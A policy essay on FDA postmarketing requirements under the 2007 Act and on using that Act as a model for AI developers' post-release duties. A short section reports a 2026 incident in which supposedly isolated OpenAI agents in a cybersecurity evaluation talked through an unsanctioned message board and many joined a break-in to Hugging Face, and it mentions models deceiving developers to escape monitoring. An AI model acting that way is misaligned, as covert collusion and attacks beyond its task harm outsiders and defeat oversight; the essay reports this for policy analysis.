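The FDA wrote that companies had fulfilled most of the requirements from the earlier years, but its own figures contradict this. Companies also fulfilled voluntary commitments about twice as often as legal requirements. This is probably because the required studies were different, not because compulsion slowed companies down. The requirements include studies in children, which often have to wait for more data from adults, and the FDA may keep its legal powers for studies that companies would rather not do. Still, the comparison is not evidence that legal force alone gets a study finished.

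Companies have done better on the promises they made before the Act. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers studies that were still open when the Act passed in September 2007. By coincidence there were also 1,636 of these, though they are a separate set. All but 34 were closed by the end of 2024, either because the company had fulfilled its promise or because the agency had released it. The FDA's drug centre oversaw 1,553 of the studies. Over those 17 years, companies fulfilled 1,119 of them, or 72 percent, and the agency released companies from another 406.

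*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a more favourable result for clinical trials. Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and identified 88 trials that companies had to run or had promised at approval. Companies had completed 76 by the end of 2023 and later published results from 67 of them. But the FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since fiscal 2018, so these trials were a small part of the total and may not be typical. Companies also published 94 percent of the efficacy trials but only 75 percent of the safety trials, which matter most for detecting another drug with risks like Vioxx's.

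Enforcement has been light. In September 2017, an FDA spokesperson said that the agency had never fined a company over a required study (Mezher 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). A search of the agency's warning letters since 2012 found only one about a required study, sent to Merck for missing deadlines in a study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. The spokesperson said that the FDA gives companies a chance to correct a violation before taking action. Of the 750 annual status reports due from companies in fiscal 2024, 101 did not arrive that year.

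### Risk plans for opioids and clozapine

There is less evidence about REMS, partly because a REMS usually covers everyone who takes the drug, which leaves no comparison group, and because the company assesses its own plan. In 2013 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reviewed 49 plans and reported that only seven had met all their goals. Leaflets and letters have done little to teach patients and doctors about risks. The FDA now uses them less and relies more on strict measures such as certifying prescribers.

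The opioid programme shows how weak a binding plan can be. From 2012 the FDA required makers of long-acting opioid painkillers to pay for training in safe prescribing, but doctors did not have to take it. In 2020 the inspector general concluded that the agency still lacked the data to tell whether the programme worked. A stricter plan covered fast-acting fentanyl products, which are dangerous for people who have not built up a tolerance to opioids. Prescribers had to enrol, but many patients without that tolerance still received the drugs.

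The problem with the clozapine REMS was its burden. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines, but it can cause a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. The REMS, introduced in 2015, required patients to have regular blood tests and their results to be on record. A missing result could delay a prescription, and patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can relapse. The FDA had stopped enforcing parts of the REMS by the time it began a full review in 2023.

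The agency used Sentinel, its health records system, in that review to see how many patients were having the tests and to examine cases of low blood counts, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). In November 2024 outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the plan was not necessary for safe use. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it would end the plan, and did so on 13 June. The risk remained, and the FDA still recommended blood tests, but pharmacies no longer had to check for the results.

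Congress had told the FDA to avoid undue burdens on access, but in this case the agency took ten years to correct one. The correction depended on evidence about how the plan worked in practice, which the opioid programme lacked. Sentinel data also supported removing a REMS for alosetron, a bowel drug, after rates of a dangerous complication were found to be consistent with the label.

### Safety signals and Sentinel

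Sentinel has met the target Congress set for its size. By April 2024 it was collecting new data on 128.7 million people. Each insurer keeps its own patients' records, runs an analysis program that Sentinel sends out, and returns only summary results, which Sentinel's operations centre combines for the FDA.

Sentinel has informed some decisions, though not many for a system of its size. From 2016 to 2021 the FDA used Sentinel's main analysis system to evaluate 133 safety concerns and reached a regulatory decision on 54, according to *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk...* (2023). The Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the system under contract to the FDA, counted 86 studies from 2022 to 2024. These studies contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal, and in 17 cases they helped the agency conclude that no action was needed.

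One of the label changes began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to check how often children took beta-blockers and how often those children had dangerously low blood sugar, then approved new warnings. The 17 decisions not to act are also useful, because a false alarm can frighten patients away from a drug that helps them.

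Sentinel's main limitation is that insurance claims record diagnoses and prescriptions but leave out much of the clinical detail. From 2016 to 2024, the FDA judged its main Sentinel system insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns (58 percent). By the end of 2024, it had judged the system sufficient for 26 serious risks identified during its review of applications, and so had taken on those studies itself.

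Spontaneous reports have led to far more action. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers 603 possible safety signals that the FDA drew from such reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them and had taken action on 322 of those (78 percent), including a label change in 319 cases.

The researchers then looked for independent support for the FDA's decisions on signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these signals. The researchers found relevant published research on 57 of them, and it corroborated the FDA's decision on 17. They found Sentinel assessments for only four, and none corroborated the FDA's decision. Four is too few to show that Sentinel and the FDA generally disagree, and the agency may have had unpublished evidence. But Sentinel seems to have had little part in the FDA's everyday decisions about those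 signals.

This matters because spontaneous reports are poor at revealing an increase in a common illness, which was the problem with Vioxx. Sentinel can also search for unexpected harms, and since 2022 the FDA has done this routinely for some widely used new drugs. By the end of 2024, the FDA had looked into two statistically significant alerts from these searches and decided that neither needed a full evaluation.

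### Missing trial results

Publishing trial results is now a legal duty, but many companies and researchers do not comply. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the public website. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing or might not have passed the website's quality checks.

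Until then, the FDA had pursued few of them. Since 2013 it had sent 232 preliminary notices but only eight formal notices of noncompliance, and it had imposed no fines, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The daily fines cannot begin until the FDA sends a formal notice. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

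FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". But two lawyers who advise drug companies said in Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that many researchers do not know about the duty, or forget it while they focus on publishing in a journal. Reminders should work well on researchers who forget, but a company hiding a bad result may respond only to a credible threat.

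The FDA's formal notices on trial reporting seem to work. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, found that they had been "highly successful in yielding compliance", although the FDA had issued only five by then. If so, the 2007 Act gave the agency an effective way to enforce trial reporting, which it has rarely used.

### Herder's criticism and the FDA's defence

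Matthew Herder, who directs the Health Law Institute at Dalhousie University in Canada, argues that weak follow-up is especially harmful because the FDA relies on later studies to justify earlier approval. He says that since the 1990s the agency has let more drugs onto the market with limited evidence, on condition that companies supply the rest later. Herder interviewed 23 current and former FDA leaders for an article published in 2019. He told Brennan (2019), in *New Research Questions FDA's Reliance on and Inability to Enforce Postmarketing Requirements*, that they knew how hard the conditions were to enforce but were "fiercely defensive" of relying on them.

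Some of the trouble begins with the FDA's descriptions of the studies it requires, which can be vague, perhaps because officials do not want to delay an approval while they settle the details. Among 110 trials that the agency required between 2009 and 2012, many descriptions did not specify how many patients to enrol or what to compare the drug with. Herder also thinks that companies comply mainly to stay on good terms with the FDA because they hope to win approval for further uses of the same drug. That would help to explain why many studies get done without fines, but it would also mean that the agency has little influence over a company with no further application to make.

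Herder thinks it is even harder for the FDA to act on a study's results. By the time a trial shows that a drug does not work, patients believe in it and companies have money at stake. One official told Herder that removing such a drug "becomes a political nightmare". In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, based on an indirect measure of benefit. The follow-up trial found no meaningful benefit, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

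Makena received accelerated approval, a pathway older than the 2007 Act, and the dispute was over its effectiveness rather than its safety. In December 2022, Congress made it easier to withdraw drugs approved this way. In response to safety problems, the FDA often changes labels but rarely removes a drug, which fits part of Herder's argument. Only 1.4 percent of the drugs that Doernberg and colleagues studied left the market for safety reasons. Early approval also leaves more to discover later. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 later had a safety action, usually a new warning on the label, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*.

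The FDA had answered a similar criticism in 2017, when an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that companies had completed only 54 percent of studies after five or six years. Agency officials replied that the figure combined legally required studies with voluntary ones and did not account for justified delays. They added that new science can make a study impossible or pointless, and that 89 percent of the studies required under the 2007 Act were on schedule in 2015. The critics agreed that oversight had improved, and credited the FDA with clearing much of the old backlog, setting deadlines and creating a public database.

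The officials had a point about mixing requirements with commitments, but separating them does not seem to help their case. In the fiscal 2018 figures, companies had fulfilled a smaller share of the requirements than of the commitments. The officials' point about justified delays is fair to companies, but patients taking the drug still lack the study's results even when the delay is justified.

In a later article, *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Herder suggested changing who decides when to act on new evidence, a remedy that resembles David Graham's call for an independent safety office. As a precedent, he cited the review of drugs already on sale that followed the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help, and the academy assembled 180 specialists into 30 panels. By the early 1980s the programme had assessed more than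 3,400 drugs.

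## 2023 to 2026: the Act as a model for AI developers' duties after release

Since 2023 many people have called for an "FDA for AI", and most of them have meant premarket approval. In 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. The 2007 Act instead offers a precedent for post-deployment duties, which are legal obligations that continue or begin after a developer releases a model.

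### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed duties for AI developers before and after release in *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, with the riskiest class of medical device. Its main proposal was an approval gate that would put the burden of proof on developers. Developers would also have to report incidents and near misses, and regulators would have the power to demand new evidence. Developers and hosting companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

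The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) discussed the 2007 Act by name. The institute, a US research group critical of the large technology companies, valued the Act mainly for disclosure, because it required companies to share some of their data and the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals. But it saw "a significant drop in the agency's ability to act" once a drug was on sale. The Act's record of late studies and rare fines supports that judgement. A legislature that copied only the 2007 Act would be copying the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, which are weaker than its powers before approval.

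On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June called for only a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models", as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. It also cut the period for reviewing a model to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

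In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. A second executive order and an industry accord followed on 29 September. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

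Yet that summer the same administration had forced a model off the market. Londoño (2026) describes the episode in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. When the developer Anthropic widened access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce the rule selectively, so it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards, after private talks.

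Federal AI policy therefore looks much like drug policy before 2007. The government can ask a company to cooperate, or it can try to remove the product, but it has few formal powers in between.

### The Act's powers and their nearest AI equivalents

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission has been able to fine those developers since 2 August 2026. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Article 55 requires incident reports for general-purpose models, and Measure 3.5 of an accompanying code of practice covers monitoring after release. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, apply instead to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

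California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* is therefore wrong to state that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU required reports of AI incidents.

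Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

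The table compares the powers in the 2007 Act with the closest AI rules already on the books.

| Power in the 2007 Act | Closest AI rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Order a study of a suspected danger | EU: developers must evaluate the riskiest models, and the Commission can run its own evaluation | A US power to order a study |
| Order a new warning by a deadline | EU: the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk | A fixed timetable like the FDA's, and any federal US equivalent |
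| Restrict who may use the product, and how | EU: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. US: export controls, as with Claude Fable | A US law that ties restrictions to a specific risk |
| Make companies register trials and post results | California: developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model | A duty to list a test publicly before running it |
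| Search many organisations' records for harm | EU: developers monitor their own models | A government system that searches across companies |

The lack of a duty to register tests is easy to overlook because developers already publish long reports on their models. But outsiders cannot tell from a report written after the tests whether the developer dropped an evaluation or changed what it was measuring. A public list of planned evaluations would settle at least some arguments like the one over the cut-off date in the VIGOR trial. It could also take little work, since a developer would only have to post a description of each test before starting it.

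Congress's proposals would not fill most of the other gaps. Blocking a dangerous model is like refusing or withdrawing approval for a drug, which the FDA could already do before 2007. The 2007 Act let the FDA require further study or a stronger warning while a drug stayed on sale, and many AI models will probably need the same. The SAFE AI Act would go further than the 2007 Act in one respect, because its evaluators would work inside the companies, whereas the FDA usually relies on a drug's maker to run the study.

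### How AI models differ from drugs

The FDA has influence over a company with a drug on sale partly because the company will need approval for its next one. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that because drug companies make most of their money from new products, even a profitable company has strong reasons to behave well toward the agency that must approve them. An AI regulator with no say over future releases would lack this source of influence.

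Larger fines could replace some of it. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of a year's turnover is

0.03 × 365 = about 11 days of revenue,

compared with about a day and a half of Vioxx sales for the largest fine under the 2007 Act. That is still an affordable sum for a rich company, and the AI Now Institute warns that technology firms already treat fines as a line in the budget. Another option would be to bar a developer with overdue safety studies from releasing its next model. This would give the regulator some of the FDA's influence without requiring it to approve every release.

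Unlike a drug, an AI model may also change after release, because developers update it and customers retrain it or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule. If a model has changed between two incidents, the second may reveal little about the first. Many required drug studies are still unfinished after six years. An AI model may be obsolete long before that, so an order to study one would need a deadline of weeks or months.

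The ability to change a model is also an advantage. A developer can alter a model that runs on its own servers for every user at once, whereas a new drug label works only if doctors read it and prescribe differently. When Fable came back, it passed more requests to less capable models, according to Londoño. A law for AI could therefore require corrections in many cases where the FDA can order only a warning.

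Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so they cannot recall a model as Merck could recall Vioxx from pharmacies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that many people use open models through cloud companies, which still receive data on that use. Those companies could remove a dangerous model from their services, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed. Neither they nor the developer can control a copy on someone's own computer, so for open models most of the protection has to come before release.

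### What developers' logs could show

Developers and hosting companies have a record of how people use their products, which drug makers lack. Reports of AI incidents, like spontaneous reports about drugs, come without a count of users, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that wide use can make a system look more harmful. Suppose 50 people report dangerous medical advice from one chatbot and 10 report it from another. If the first chatbot answered ten times as many medical questions, its rate of reported failures is half that of the second. Usage logs could supply the counts needed to calculate these rates.

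A chatbot's log normally ends with the conversation, so it shows less about what happened next than an insurance record, which can contain both a prescription for Vioxx and a heart attack six months later. Stein and colleagues want governments to link usage data with incident reports and with evidence of wider effects, such as changes in employment. They acknowledge that people expect their conversations to be private and that companies do not want competitors to see which industries use their models.

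AI developers could get around the privacy problem as Sentinel's insurers do, by running a regulator's queries on their own records and returning only counts. But an AI developer would be searching for faults in its own product, whereas the insurers do not make the drugs they check, so someone independent would have to audit the developer's answers.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favour starting with incident reports. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users could report others voluntarily. They cite Sentinel as a system that began narrow and later expanded, and they warn that vague or broad criteria would give an agency too many reports of little value. Their short list includes security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model, both of which occurred in the most serious incident of 2026.

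### An incident before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

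Both companies published accounts of the break-in, but *The Courtesy Regime*, a newsletter article, argues that no state, federal or European rule then required them to. A duty that began only when a developer released a model might not cover such an event. California's law does not have this limit, but it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, except in evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour.

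Drug law has a better precedent than the 2007 Act for reporting harm that occurs before release. A company testing an unapproved drug must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. An equivalent rule for AI would apply during training and testing and cover harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face as well as to customers.

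### Arguments against copying the FDA

Londoño opposes FDA-style vetting of AI, arguing that officials who can decide when a model is safe enough to release will favour established companies or punish those out of political favour. Londoño argues that this danger is greater with AI than with drugs because people use AI to express themselves. Yet Londoño thinks the White House's informal system may be even worse. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic had no formal way to appeal.

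The 2007 Act addresses part of this complaint, because its procedure for label changes requires the FDA to give its reasons and lets the company appeal. A similar procedure for AI would have required the government to explain its objection to Fable and let Anthropic contest it, but it would not stop officials from choosing targets for political reasons. Still, Londoño also wants Congress to replace the current system with one that sets clear criteria and limits officials' power, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the government should be able to hold a model back before release.

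Some supporters of stricter rules worry instead that duties after release will become an excuse for releasing models too early. Matthew Herder makes much the same criticism of the FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell cite evidence that supports it. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

The worry is weaker where there is no approval stage. American developers can already release a model without federal permission, so a duty to keep studying it would add to their obligations. Drug law developed in roughly the same way, starting with products already on sale. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a 1906 law let the government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, decades before it could keep a new one off. But the worry would become serious if Congress passed post-deployment duties instead of an approval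 bill such as the MONITOR Act.

Duties after release also suit harms that build up gradually better than sudden ones. Vioxx caused thousands of separate heart attacks, so an earlier warning would have prevented many of them. A model that helped someone start an epidemic might do most of its harm before a regulator could act. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about learning from experience in general, and suggest that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

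### Whether the incidents of 2026 will lead to a law

Congress strengthened drug law in 1938, 1962 and 2007, each time after a scandal. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, suggested that the United States might be in a period like the one just before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

Some of what followed resembles the Vioxx affair. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026). Eight days later, Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Like Graham's testimony on Vioxx, the report made insiders' safety concerns public,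 but Graham spoke under oath about a drug that millions had taken, while these employees were worried about models the public had not yet used. California's law protects employees who assess the gravest risks if they report them, but it cannot require Congress to hold a hearing.

The lack of a federal statute so far is weak evidence against the forecast, because early December 2026 is only about five months after the break-in. Five months after Vioxx was withdrawn, Congress was still two and a half years from passing the 2007 Act. A stronger reason for doubt is that the break-in has no known deaths or injuries to compare with those of 1937 or the thalidomide disaster. AI law also has no equivalent of the drug fees whose approaching expiry forced Congress to act in 2007. Supporters could try to attach AI rules to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, but Congress could pass that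 bill just as easily without them.

The 2007 Act also gave new powers to an agency that already had staff, money and a century of experience. The FDA's total budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had $10 million that year, Gailmard and colleagues report. Congress would have to build most of an AI regulator from scratch, which gives opponents more to object to.

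However, the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its law in 2025 without a disaster comparable to Vioxx, so a scandal is not always necessary. California's legislators drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that supported reporting of harmful incidents, much as Congress had drawn on the Institute of Medicine's review of drug safety. The incidents of 2026 may have more effect on what happens to proposals like these than on whether anyone writes them.

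Courts may act before Congress does. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, compares AI with drugs whose full risks appear only in use. She argues that lawsuits can force companies to reveal what they have learned. California's suit could do this if it gets far enough that OpenAI must hand over internal documents. If it settles before then, the public might learn little beyond what the two companies have already chosen to disclose.
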